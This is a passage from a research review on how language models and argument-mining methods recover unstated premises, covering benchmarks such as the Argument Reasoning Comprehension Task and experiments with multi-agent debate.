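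Reading a model's argument is not enough to establish which premises it used. A model that does not mention a premise may accept it, may never have considered it, or may privately reject it, and a reason the model does state may not have influenced its answer. The best test is to change the premise and see whether the answer changes, as Anthropic did by replacing "spider" with "ant".

A debate sometimes provides a rough version of this test. In one of Qian's debates, a model called Inkling completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. GPT-5.6 Terra shared that view but challenged two of Inkling's reasons: that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and kept its answer, so the answer evidently didn't depend on those two premises.

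Reported agreement is a poorer guide. Qian gave agents 50 opinion questions and instructed them before each turn either to seek common ground or to stress-test the other side's position. The models included three versions of GPT-5.6. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under the friendly instruction and in 10% to 19% under the hostile one. Yet they ended with the option they started with in more than 92% of comparisons. Much of the agreement and disagreement in the transcripts reflected the instructions.

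Most of the evidence from models' inner workings comes from small models. Batra and colleagues tested models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the largest in Ni and Zou's study has 27 billion. Both kinds of test need access to these inner workings, which companies rarely give outsiders for their most capable systems. Anthropic has shown that the J-lens also works on Claude, which is much larger, but its experiments did not involve debates.

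## How do argument-mining methods recover an unstated premise?

Working out by hand which premises an argument needs is slow, so researchers are trying to automate it with argument mining, which extracts claims, premises and their relations from text. Ordinary argument mining covers only what a writer stated. Recovering an unstated premise adds the last three of the five steps in this table, and most of the systems described below perform only some of the five.

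| Step | Takes in | Gives out | Bridge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split | Raw text | Segments marked as claims or reasons | Claim: the bridge will carry a ten-tonne lorry tomorrow. Reason: it carried them last year. |
| 2. Link | Two segments and the text around them | Support, attack or no relation | The reason supports the claim. |
| 3. Detect a gap | A reason and the claim it supports | A decision on whether anything is missing | The reason doesn't guarantee the claim. |
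| 4. Fill the gap | The incomplete argument | One or more candidate premises | "The bridge has not weakened since last year." |
| 5. Check | The completed argument | A verdict on whether the claim now follows | It follows, provided that an unweakened bridge can bear the same load again. |

### Linking segments and finding gaps

Linking the parts of an argument is already difficult. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had language models label ordered pairs of segments from the same paragraph of a persuasive essay as support, attack or no relation. The order matters because a reason supports a claim and not the other way round.

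They scored each label with F1, which combines the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and runs from 0 to 1. Their best method averaged 0.585 across the three labels, with 0.698 for unrelated pairs, 0.630 for support and 0.427 for attack, although the test contained only 42 attacks. People had already marked the segments, so any mistakes in splitting the text would add to these errors. If a program misses a support link, the later steps won't search for the premise behind it, and if it reports a link that isn't there, they will add a premise that was never part of the argument.

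An argument has a logical gap if its stated premises P do not entail its conclusion c, written P ⊬ c. Almost every everyday argument has one, so researchers have to decide which gaps are worth reporting. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, counted a gap only if the missing statement took a stance on Covid-19 or immigration. They found such a gap in about a third of 1,482 tweets. The missing part was a premise in 87.5% of those tweets and the conclusion in the rest.

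Most of the annotators called more than two hours of the task a day "excruciating", and they often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.516 on whether a tweet had a gap in its argument. Agreement was 0.018 in an early training round and rose to 0.454 after the annotators had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion and the researchers had defined the topics more narrowly.

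Pastor and Oostdijk then trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to detect the gaps. On 149 new tweets, it found 71% of the gaps, but only 54% of the tweets it flagged had a gap. They describe these experiments as preliminary, and larger models may do better.

### Schemes and critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued about 60 recurring patterns of everyday argument, known as argumentation schemes. Each scheme lists the premises its pattern requires. An analyst matches an argument to a scheme, fills in the premises the text states, and uses the scheme to identify the missing ones.

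One tweet in Pastor and Oostdijk's collection argues that nobody had proved that the Covid-19 vaccine prevents infection, because the health official Deborah Birx says so. This fits the scheme called argument from position to know:

- S is in a position to know about subject D. (Missing)
- S asserts p about D. (Stated: Birx says there was no proof.)
- Therefore, p. (Stated: there was no proof.)

The unstated premise is that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. An argumentation scheme is useful because it limits which premises an analyst may add.

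Each scheme also has critical questions, which test the premises assumed in arguments of that kind. *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who went without sunscreen yesterday, was fine, and concludes that a friend doesn't need it today. This is an argument from analogy, so the critical questions are whether the two days have similar weather and whether the two people have similar skin. The bridge argument also relies on an analogy, between tomorrow and last year, so the matching question is whether the bridge is in the same condition. A critical question can therefore bring up a hidden premise without asserting it.

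Calvo Figueras and Agerri measured how well models write such questions. They collected 220 passages from debates and online discussions and produced 4,976 questions about them, some from Walton's templates and some from a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers judged 61% of these useful, meaning that an answer could challenge an argument in the passage. Then 11 models, all now old, wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. The share of useful questions, averaged over three automatic scoring methods, ranged from 42% to 57% across models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring highest. GPT-4o led with 53% under the scoring method that agreed best with human judgement.

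Some models relied on stock questions. About half the questions from the two Qwen2.5-VL models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence the speaker provides for a claim. That question is often reasonable, but it is about support for a stated claim, so it can miss a premise the speaker left out.

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes the system that won a competition on the same data. Its prompt names the schemes present in the passage and supplies their question templates. The model writes a set of questions, then a second prompt tells it to act as a strict and sceptical judge and select the best three.

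### Having a language model write the missing link

A more direct method is to ask a language model for the missing premise. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a premise and a claim and asked for one, two or three short statements leading from the premise to the claim.

A later study by the same researchers, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), includes the argument that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they smell. When asked for one premise, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. When asked for a chain, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that these pollute the air, and so on, ending with effects on human health. The chain makes every step visible,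 but it also attributes a theory of decomposition to someone who may have objected only to the smell.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system that checks and revises what the model writes:

1. A language model looks for fallacies in the argument, then lists all its premises, stated and unstated, with the conclusion.
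2. The model translates the list into logical formulas, and a solver (a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together) checks that the premises entail the conclusion.
3. The solver removes premises that no proof uses, and the model translates the rest back into English.
4. A model acting as judge compares the result with the original. It asks whether the premises are accurate, whether any necessary one is missing and whether any is superfluous.
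5. If a check fails, the model receives feedback and tries again.

The researchers ran this on 3,175 arguments. The reconstructions averaged about eight premises, of which GPT-5.2 classified 41% as unstated.

On a test set, every reconstruction from the system was valid, meaning its premises entailed its conclusion. With a plain prompt and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 produced valid reconstructions in 80.8% of cases. But validity is weak evidence that a reconstruction is faithful to the original. An earlier version of the system also reached 100% validity, yet the judge preferred its output in only 21.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 48.8% for GPT-5.2. A typical mistake was to turn "this medicine reduces cold symptoms" into a premise about all medicines.

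When an argument's premises are not meant to guarantee its conclusion, as in generalisations from examples, Ryu and colleagues add the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Passing the solver's check then shows only that the model has written the formula correctly.

### Completing an argument in logic

Logic-based methods treat the missing premise as something to search for. Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, in *Elucidating Arguments Maps in Propositional Logic*, use the argument "it is a square, the sum of its corners is 360 degrees". They represent each statement by a letter:

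- s: it is a square
- f: it has four corners
- e: each corner is 90 degrees
- t: the sum of its corners is 360 degrees

The symbol ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ⊢ means "entails". The reconstruction then goes as follows:

1. **Test the stated argument.** The only premise is s and the claim is t. A solver doesn't know what the letters stand for, so it finds a case where s is true and t is false. Therefore s ⊬ t, and the argument has a gap.
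2. **Add s → (f ∧ e).** If it is a square, it has four corners and each is 90 degrees. Together with s, this gives f ∧ e, but t still doesn't follow.
3. **Add (f ∧ e) → t.** If it has four corners of 90 degrees each, they sum to 360 degrees. Together with f ∧ e, this gives t.
4. **Check the result.** The solver adds ¬t to the three premises and finds that the four formulas cannot all be true. Therefore {s, s → (f ∧ e), (f ∧ e) → t} ⊢ t.

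Ben-Naim and colleagues also require the premises to be consistent and minimal. These three are consistent because all of them are true when s, f, e and t are true. Without the consistency requirement, a program could complete the argument by adding "it is not a square", since contradictory premises entail everything in classical logic. The three premises are minimal because the claim no longer follows if any one of them is removed. The minimality requirement excludes irrelevant additions, such as the colour of the square.

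Other completions pass the same tests. One is s → t, "if it is a square, its corners sum to 360 degrees", which merely repeats the argument. Another is the pair s → f and f → t, which relies on the fact that the corners of any four-sided figure sum to 360 degrees and does not mention right angles. There is no logical reason to prefer either explanation, and the speaker could have had either in mind.

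The search also needs a source of premises. Ben-Naim and colleagues assume a knowledge base, which is a set of formulas that a program can add to an argument. The program can't complete the argument if no formula in the set links squares to corners, and it can fill the gap with a false formula if the set contains one that fits.

Everyday premises usually allow exceptions, which the "if … then" of classical logic can't express well. *A Logic-based Framework for Decoding Enthymemes in Argument Maps* (David and Hunter, 2025) therefore uses default rules, written α : β / γ. Such a rule lets us conclude γ if α holds and nothing shows that β is false. In the bridge example, α could be "the bridge carried ten-tonne lorries last year", β "it has not weakened" and γ "it will carry one tomorrow". An engineer's report of serious rust would show that β is false and block the conclusion, even though α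 still holds.

David and Hunter's program completes all the arguments in a discussion at once. It searches for the set of default rules under which as many arguments as possible support or attack one another in the way argument mining indicated. It would therefore tend to reject a premise that completes one argument but makes the replies to it nonsensical.

### Combining generation with logic

Feng and Hunter use a language model to supply the premises that a knowledge base would otherwise have to contain. A parser turns every sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and another program turns the graph into a formula. Two sentences rarely use identical words, so the system compares the meanings of their parts. "A tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" have a similarity of 0.85, above a threshold of 0.6, so the system represents both with the same letter in its formulas. A separate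 model flags parts that contradict each other, and a solver tests whether the claim follows from the premises.

Their first study used two collections in which people had written a correct linking premise for every item. One is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, described below. The other, ANLI, consists of pairs of events from short stories. In one item, Jane teaches piano but spends the morning drinking coffee, and the linking premise is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table shows how often the system confirmed that the claim followed in 250 items from each collection.

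| Premise added | Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 49.6% |
| Written by people | 29.2% | 52.0% |
| Generated, one step | 48.0% | 62.4% |
| Generated, two steps | 49.6% | 66.0% |
| Generated, three steps | 56.0% | 71.6% |

The generated premises helped, but the premises that people had written and checked made almost no difference. In one argument, the writer claims that comment sections have not failed because the writer looks forward to reading them. The human-written premise is that comment sections are a welcome distraction from work. A reader sees the connection at once, but a solver cannot derive the conclusion without a rule that a welcome distraction has not failed. Premises therefore seem to help the system when they spell out small steps, whether or not they capture the argument better.

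The claim should follow in every item in that comparison, so a system that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Feng and Hunter also ran tests in which half the items had an unhelpful premise. On the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, the best F1 for recognising that a claim follows was 0.21 with the human premises and 0.58 with three generated steps.

The second study used argument graphs of 112 short texts. These diagrams show which statements in a text support or attack others. Feng and Hunter took 420 pairs of statements, divided equally between support, attack and no relation, so guessing would score about 33%. The system classified 42.6% correctly with no added premise, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with a chain of four. Adding a fifth lowered the score slightly.

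The researchers told the language model whether the first statement supported or attacked the second before it wrote the premises, and they generated no premises for unrelated pairs. The results therefore don't measure how well the system would identify relations in a new text. Even when given the relation, the system confirmed only about half of the support and attack relations.

### The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task

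Written premises are hard to score, so *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) uses a multiple-choice format instead. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, only one of which correctly links the reason to the claim.

In one item, the claim is that declawing cats should be illegal, and the reason is that they need their claws for defence and instinct. The researchers first asked what would make this reason support the opposite claim. One answer is "most house cats don't face enemies". Reversing it gives "most house cats face enemies", a plausible warrant for the original argument. Stating this warrant also reveals a weakness in the argument, since somebody could question whether most house cats face enemies.

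Crowd workers built the items in eight steps, starting with 5,000 reader comments from debates on the *New York Times* website:

1. They identified 2,884 comments that took a side.
2. They marked 5,119 passages that gave a reason.
3. They summarised the reasons, producing 4,294 short versions.
4. They judged which claim each reason suggested by itself. The researchers kept 1,955 reasons that suggested the writer's own claim.
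5. They wrote 5,342 alternative warrants, which connect a reason to the opposite claim.
6. They checked that each alternative warrant related to its reason, which left 3,791, and rated how logical it was.
7. They took the 2,613 most logical ones and changed as little as possible to make them support the original claim. This gave 2,447 correct warrants.
8. They checked that only one warrant in each pair fitted the argument, and an expert settled disputes. This left 1,970 items.

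The method works only when the reason could plausibly support the opposite position, so the task leaves out arguments whose reasons already contain the writer's position.

In a 2018 competition, all but one of the systems scored 60% or less, where guessing would score 50%. A year later, the language model BERT reached 77% in its best run, close to the 80% average of people without training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this surprising because the items require knowledge that the model hadn't been given. They discovered that particular words predicted many of the answers. In 64% of the items, "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant was the correct one 61% of the time. Words such as "is", "do" and "are" were also predictive. The seventh step may have created some of these patterns, since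 adding "not" reverses a sentence's meaning with few changes.

Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, so it had no argument to complete. Its best run still scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the score by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. Because these figures sum to 77%, they concluded that word cues explained the entire 77%. This method is rough, because the two gains could overlap.

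In their second, more convincing experiment, they added a copy of each item with the claim reversed, so that the wrong warrant became the right one. In one original item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, the reason is that people can choose not to use it, and the correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. In the copy, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. With the copies added, each word appears equally often in right and wrong warrants, so a model can't pick the right warrant by checking whether a particular word is present. BERT averaged 50% on this version, and its best run reached 53%.

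Newer models score higher on the task. Ryu and colleagues report 92.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model they trained on it, but such training also lets a model learn the cues. Two small models without that training scored 70% and 72%, which probably better indicates how well models of that size reason about warrants. Researchers have also had models debate such items, but a debate transcript doesn't come with two candidate premises to choose between.

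### Why recovered premises are hard to score

When people write missing premises freely, they write different ones. Pastor and Oostdijk cite an earlier study of online debates in which the premises from different annotators had only 32% of their words in common. A program can therefore get no credit for a good premise that no annotator wrote.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri ran into this problem with critical questions. They scored each new question by matching it to a question with the same meaning that people had already labelled. At first, about 35% of the new questions had no match. After they added 1,326 labelled questions from the competition, the method still missed about 5% of the useful ones. Asking a language model to label the questions directly did not solve the problem, because the model's agreement with people never exceeded 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance.

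Comparing whole reconstructions seems to work better. When Ryu and colleagues' judge chose between two reconstructions, a human expert agreed with 89.2% of the choices. But such a comparison shows only which of the two is better. Ryu and colleagues also accept that one argument can have several faithful reconstructions, so training a model to copy a single reference may be the wrong approach.

A premise can also fill the gap without being what the speaker believed. Pastor and Oostdijk say that entailment shows a reconstruction is complete but not that it is adequate, because a complete argument may still misrepresent the text. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier similarly warns that an analyst who charitably makes an argument as strong as possible may end up assessing one that nobody made.

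One false completion doesn't show that an argument fails, because the argument could rely on a more modest premise. Govier discusses a textbook rule under which an argument fails only if every possible completion contains a falsehood, and objects that nobody can check them all.

### What a debate transcript would require

Some tools for applying these methods to debates already exist. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, extracted premises from AI-generated debates one turn at a time. Given the topic, each side's claim, the text of the turn and some context, their program returns the exact passages that serve as premises, so it covers only stated premises. The system in *R-Debater* (2025) labels the argumentation schemes in a single turn and cites the evidence for each label. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), a judge model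 matches another model's moral reasoning to a scheme and rewrites the scheme's critical questions to fit the case. Habernal and colleagues caution that applying schemes to real arguments has been difficult even for Walton.

Linking would be more work in debates than in essays, because debaters respond to one another across turns. If three models each write three responses of ten segments, comparing segments only within each response gives 810 ordered pairs in total, while comparing them across the whole debate gives 8,010. The program would also have to track which model wrote each segment and whether that model later withdrew it.

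An argument-mining method would have many unstated premises to recover. In the arguments that GPT-5 models wrote for Ryu and colleagues, about 38% of the premises were unstated, compared with 40% to 52% in the human-written sources. That is still three or four per argument, or roughly 30 across nine responses of similar length.

To find the shared premises, a program would have to compare the premises it recovered from different models. It should treat "the bridge has not weakened" and "the bridge is as strong as before" as the same premise. It should not confuse either with "the bridge has weakened", although that sentence uses almost the same words as the first. Feng and Hunter's combination of a similarity measure and a contradiction check could help the program make these comparisons. The program would also have to search every turn for a sentence that states or questions the premise,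 because a premise that one model has raised is no longer hidden.

This process would miss some hidden premises because they leave no gap between a reason and a claim. One example is a presupposition of the question, which the program could catch only by analysing the question as well as the answers. Another is a false back-up, such as a mistake about what last year's lorries weighed, which would leave the inference intact.

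Even a complete list of shared premises would not show which of them are false. A solver will accept the bridge argument once somebody adds the premise that the bridge has not weakened, even if the girders have rusted through. A language model that fills the gaps may reproduce the debaters' misconceptions and present a false premise as obvious. Each premise on the list would still need checking against a source outside the debate, such as an inspection report.

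## Does debate help models identify the premise behind someone else's argument?

The strongest evidence that debate helps with hidden premises comes from an experiment in which models debated the missing premise itself. Ku and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, discuss which of two candidate premises connects a reason to a claim. In the best-performing version, the pair chose correctly 86.9% of the time, compared with 79.3% for one copy working alone.

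### Four ways to run the debate

The 444 test items came from the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, which uses arguments from newspaper readers' comments. In the Google item, for example, the agents would have to decide whether the argument needs the premise that other search engines don't redirect to Google or the premise that they all do.

Ku and colleagues varied how the agents got their positions and when they spoke. With assigned stances, one agent had to start by defending premise A and the other premise B. With chosen stances, each agent defended the premise it found more convincing. In sequential debates, the second agent read the first agent's argument before writing its own. In simultaneous debates, both agents wrote at once and responded to each other in the next round.

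Under the prompts, agents could defend their premise in early rounds but were later supposed to "prioritize consensus" and accept stronger reasoning. A debate could last up to ten rounds, and it counted as wrong if the agents still disagreed at the end.

The single model got 352 items right and 92 wrong. The table compares each kind of debate with it, item by item.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Right where the single model was wrong | Wrong where the single model was right |
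|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen stances, sequential | 86.9% | 49 | 15 |
| Chosen stances, simultaneous | 84.5% | 41 | 18 |
| Assigned stances, simultaneous | 72.1% | 32 | 64 |
| Assigned stances, sequential | 69.8% | 35 | 77 |

The best debate therefore corrected 49 of the single model's 92 errors and added 15 new ones, a net gain of 34 items. Some of the corrections may be luck, because a second run of the single model would also have fixed some errors and made others. But these chance changes should roughly cancel out, so they are unlikely to explain the net gain. Accuracy stayed between 85.1% and 86.9% when Ku and colleagues changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. People trained in the task average 91%, according to Niven and Kao.

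Assigned stances made the agents less accurate than a single model. Ku and colleagues blame overcommitment. In one debate, an agent assigned the weaker premise opened with phrases such as "It must be true that", and its opponent gave in. The scoring may also have contributed, because agents with assigned stances always started out disagreeing, and an item counted as wrong unless one of them conceded. Ku and colleagues print one debate that never reached agreement, but don't report how many such debates there were. The agents still scored above the 50% they would have got by tossing a coin to settle every item, so their arguments must have carried some information.

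### Choosing a premise and thinking of one

Ku and colleagues conclude that debate brings "otherwise tacit premises to the surface", but their agents never had to come up with a premise, because the prompt gave them both candidates. The two candidates lead to opposite claims, so comparing them shows what the argument depends on. For example, a choice between "the bridge has not weakened" and "the bridge has weakened" already shows that the bridge's condition matters. In the second bridge debate, none of the three models identified the bridge's condition as relevant.

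The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that two agents can be better than one at recognising which of two stated premises an argument needs. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments are more open-ended and may have several plausible premises.

The agents were also analysing someone else's argument, so they could work out what a newspaper reader assumed about search engines without assuming it themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether debaters notice a premise that their own answers rely on.

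When the agents chose their own stances, the debate ended as soon as they agreed, so if both began a simultaneous debate with the wrong premise, they never discussed it. This may have happened in many of the 43 items that both the single model and the best debate got wrong, though in a sequential debate the first agent could also have persuaded the second. Ku and colleagues don't say how many of these debates ended in immediate agreement.

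### Was it the exchange that helped?

If agents stop as soon as they agree, a debate might amount to little more than running the single model twice. Ku and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the benefit comes from items on which the agents initially disagree, because one agent can then reconsider in light of the other's reasons. They give examples of this. They also found no significant difference in accuracy between limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 rounds, which they take as evidence that the gain doesn't come from generating more text. But if most debates finished within five rounds, a higher limit would make little difference.

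By a rough estimate, their explanation requires the agents to have disagreed at first on at least 46 items, about one in ten. In the simultaneous debates with chosen stances, the agents made their first choice without seeing each other's. Suppose each was then as accurate as the single model, with about 352 items right. The pair finished with 375 right, a gain of 23. Exactly one agent was right in each disagreement, so settling it correctly would put the pair half an item above the agents' initial average, and settling it wrongly would put them half an item below. A gain of 23 would therefore take 46 disagreements if they settled all of them correctly, or 92, about one item in five, if they settled a quarter of them wrongly.

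Two copies of one model might disagree that often, but Ku and colleagues don't report how often the agents disagreed. If they disagreed less, they must have been more accurate than the single model from the start. Their instructions could explain that. Ku and colleagues told the single model only to select the correct implicit premise, but they told the debaters to read the claim and reason carefully, argue why their premise best filled the gap, and engage with the case for the other one. A single model with those instructions might have done better too.

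Ku and colleagues also didn't compare debate with a majority vote. A fair comparison would give the vote as many answers as the debate used, which could range from 2 to 20 per item. On Choi and colleagues' seven tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 62.0% alone and 69.9% in the best form of debate among five copies. That gain of about eight points is similar to the one in Ku's experiment, but a vote among five copies scored 72.4%. Qian cites four earlier studies for the view that debate doesn't consistently beat a well-prompted single model or a matched vote on tasks with known answers.

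It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the agents' arguments, from better instructions, and from having more than one attempt.

The word cues that helped BERT on this task are a smaller concern. Niven and Kao found that when only one of the two candidates contains "not", that candidate is correct 65% of the time in the training items but only 52% in the test items. Ku and colleagues used only the test items and didn't train GPT-4o-mini on the task. Other cues may remain, and GPT-4o-mini may have seen the published items during its original training. But either problem would probably help the single model as well as the debaters, so it wouldn't easily explain the gap between them. Running the debates on Niven and Kao's mirrored items would be a good check.

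### Stronger models and related tasks

There seems to be no published repeat of Ku's experiment with stronger models. However, some larger models now do about as well without debate. The best debate between copies of GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.869. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) gave the same task to single models. Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of 0.865 with instructions alone and 0.908 when the prompt included four solved examples. Qwen3-32B scored 0.850 without the examples and 0.876 with them.

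This comparison is rough because the ArgBench prompts also gave useful context, namely the title and a short description of the newspaper debate. Still, it suggests that a better model can help as much as a second agent. A better model also leaves less room for debate to improve scores on this task.

ArgBench doesn't settle whether a single model could get the same benefit by reasoning for longer. When Ajjour and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, Mistral-22B improved from 0.652 to 0.753, but Llama-3.3-70B fell to 0.549 and Qwen3-32B to 0.673. The drops came partly from the test's format. Qwen ran out of space before answering on 78% of items across the benchmark's argument-reasoning tasks, and Llama sometimes didn't use the required answer format. When the program couldn't find an answer, it picked one at random.

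Debate between stronger models has had mixed results on two related tasks. One task, in *Multi-Agent Dialectical Refinement for Enhanced Argument Classification* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026), was to label each statement in a student essay as the main claim, a supporting claim or a premise. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash defended the two likeliest labels, and the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the debate. This method scored 85.7 out of 100, compared with 84.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone with the same definitions.

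The debaters in that system also had assigned stances, but debate didn't reduce accuracy as it did in Ku's experiment. This may be because a separate judge made the decision, so neither debater had to persuade the other.

Baba and Chudziak then used the same design to decide whether one statement supports or attacks another. Debating every pair scored 0.561, while Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 0.578. When the system debated only the 14% of pairs about which a first model was least certain, the score rose to 0.585. The improvement is small, and the researchers chose the cut-off after seeing how different values performed. But the result fits Ku and colleagues' view that debate is most useful when there is some initial doubt.

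### Attacking a premise that nobody supplied

Models can also look for someone else's hidden premise without a list of candidates. In *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT*, Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) set out to create a practice opponent for students of competitive debating. They give the example of the argument that schools should abolish homework because it takes up free time, and they suggest that a strong reply would attack the unstated premise that free time is more productive.

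In one study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B wrote counter-arguments to 100 arguments from a debating website, each in favour of a different topic. Each model worked alone, so the study tests prompts rather than debate.

In the most thorough approach, the model listed the argument's stated and unstated premises, chose one to attack, and wrote the counter-argument. Debate experts helped define a good target as a premise that is important to the argument but not well explained or supported. A second approach considered only stated premises, and a third did the same without the experts' criteria. Ozaki and colleagues ran each approach both as a series of prompts and as a single prompt, which made six methods. The seventh method only asked for a counter-argument.

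GPT-4o then ranked the results in two groups. One group contained the separate-prompt methods and the simple request, and the other contained the single-prompt methods and the same request. The table shows how often each method ranked near the top of its group for overall strength.

| Method | Separate prompts | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and unstated premises, with criteria | 73% | 65% |
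| Stated premises only, with criteria | 34% | 52% |
| Stated premises only, no criteria | 16% | 36% |
| Simple request for a counter-argument | 76% | 53% |

In both groups, considering unstated premises worked better than considering only stated ones. But when the model worked through separate prompts, even the most thorough method did slightly worse than the simple request. It did better than the simple request only when a single prompt contained all the instructions.

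The figures in the two columns aren't directly comparable, so Ozaki and colleagues also compared the two versions of each method head to head. The single-prompt version of the most thorough method won 65% of comparisons on overall strength and 73% on attacking a more implicit premise. For the method without criteria, the two versions were about equal on overall strength, with the single-prompt version winning 49%.

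Ozaki and colleagues suggest three reasons why a single prompt worked better than splitting the task into steps. The model may lose sight of the topic's overall point when the task is split up. An invented premise in an early step can also cause errors in later steps. Finally, choosing the best premise to attack is hard as a separate task. In their earlier work, experts agreed with only 79% of the premises that GPT-4 considered good targets. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

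One example shows how choosing a premise can go wrong. An argument that feminism is still necessary cites domestic violence, low conviction rates for rape and unequal pay. Under the most thorough method, which uses separate prompts, the model attacked the pay statistic, a stated premise and only one of several pieces of evidence. Given the simple request, it replied that society is already dealing with these problems. That reply comes closer to the unstated premise that feminism is still needed to solve them, even though the request did not ask the model to look for a premise.

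The evidence that the single prompt works better depends heavily on GPT-4o's rankings. Human experts ranked a sample of 40, but their published rankings cover only the separate-prompt methods and the simple request. The experts agreed with one another only modestly (0.30 to 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-4o's agreement with them was lower, at 0.24 to 0.26. GPT-4o also wrote some of the counter-arguments it ranked.

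The separate prompts make the model write out its list of premises and identify the one it will attack, so a reader can check both. This is an advantage for finding hidden premises, but these rankings don't measure it. The single prompt tells the model to output only the counter-argument, which may attack a hidden premise without stating it.

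## Which changes to a debate make the debaters test their own assumptions?

A model that can find a weak premise in someone else's argument may never look for one in its own. Researchers have tried many changes to make debating models more critical, but some help only if a model has already raised a doubt. In the second bridge debate, no model questions whether the bridge is as strong as it was last year, so such a change would not help. The table shows what each kind of change needs before it can expose a false premise.

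| Change to the debate | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Pass on or compare conflicting responses | At least one response that doesn't rely on the premise |
| Make agents write out their assumptions | An agent that realises its argument needs the premise |
| Ask critical questions | A question aimed at the right kind of premise |
| Appoint a critic | A critic that thinks of attacking the premise |
| Use records of past debates | A similar debate with a known outcome |
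| Mix model families | A model that doesn't hold the premise |

### Protecting a doubt that already exists

Several methods change which responses the models read. The method in *Hear Both Sides* (2026) passes on responses that disagree with one another, so that repeated answers don't crowd out the rest. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) measure how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are after each round, and a trained program then chooses which peers' responses each model reads. Both methods should make the other models more likely to read a lone dissenting response. If all three models say yes to the bridge for the same reason, neither method has a dissenting response to pass on.

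Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, look for the point where the models' reasoning diverges. Their program splits each response into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing to form a tree. Wherever the tree branches, another model compares the next few steps of each branch. Its instructions include checking whether any new assumption is explicit and well supported. In a problem about sharing pizzas, this model rejected a branch that had added a person called Kate to the headcount without any basis in the question.

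The method works well when a minority is right. On grade-school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, it chose the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a model that judged the full responses. On competition problems, the figures were 82% and 73%.

But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can do little when all the agents follow the same incorrect reasoning. A premise that every response states becomes part of the tree's trunk, which the auditing model receives as context for judging the branches. The model also checks whether each branch is coherent with that context, so a branch that rejected a shared false step could even receive a lower score.

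Estornell and Liu proposed three changes to debates. Diversity pruning keeps the responses that differ most from one another, and quality pruning keeps the ones most relevant to the question. Misconception refutation has a model look for misconceptions in the responses and correct them. These changes improved accuracy on four common tests.

Under their formula, pruning limits the double counting but still leaves the model more confident than before. In the earlier example, a model started with a 70% belief that the bridge was sound, and three plain yeses raised it to 95%. If the program passes on only one of those yeses, the belief rises to 82%, and nobody has mentioned that the bridge may have weakened. Misconception refutation is the only one of the three that could bring this up without a dissenter. It would depend on the correcting model not sharing the misconception, which is doubtful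 if that model has the same training as the debaters.

### Replying claim by claim

Another approach is to make the debaters write down what they rely on. Wang and Yang do this with a set of prompts called the Grounded Debate Protocol. Each agent writes its reasoning as separate claims and supports each one with a ground, which is a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the second round, it must agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent, and it must give a ground for any disagreement. It should change its answer only if it reads a more compelling ground or finds a factual error in its own reasoning.

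In the atropine example, the protocol would have made each agent name the mechanism it relied on, and another agent could have objected to that claim directly.

Contradictions became more visible under the protocol. Among the 50 least aligned correct answers on each dataset, agents cited contradictory facts in 12 MedQA cases and 15 MedThink-Bench cases, compared with two and one in ordinary debate. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the protocol eliminated the most common kind of mismatch, so other kinds made up more of the 50. But across all the MedQA questions that could be scored, 9.8% of matched steps contradicted each other after debate under the protocol, compared with 3.5% after ordinary debate, which suggests that the format reveals conflicts that looser prose would hide.

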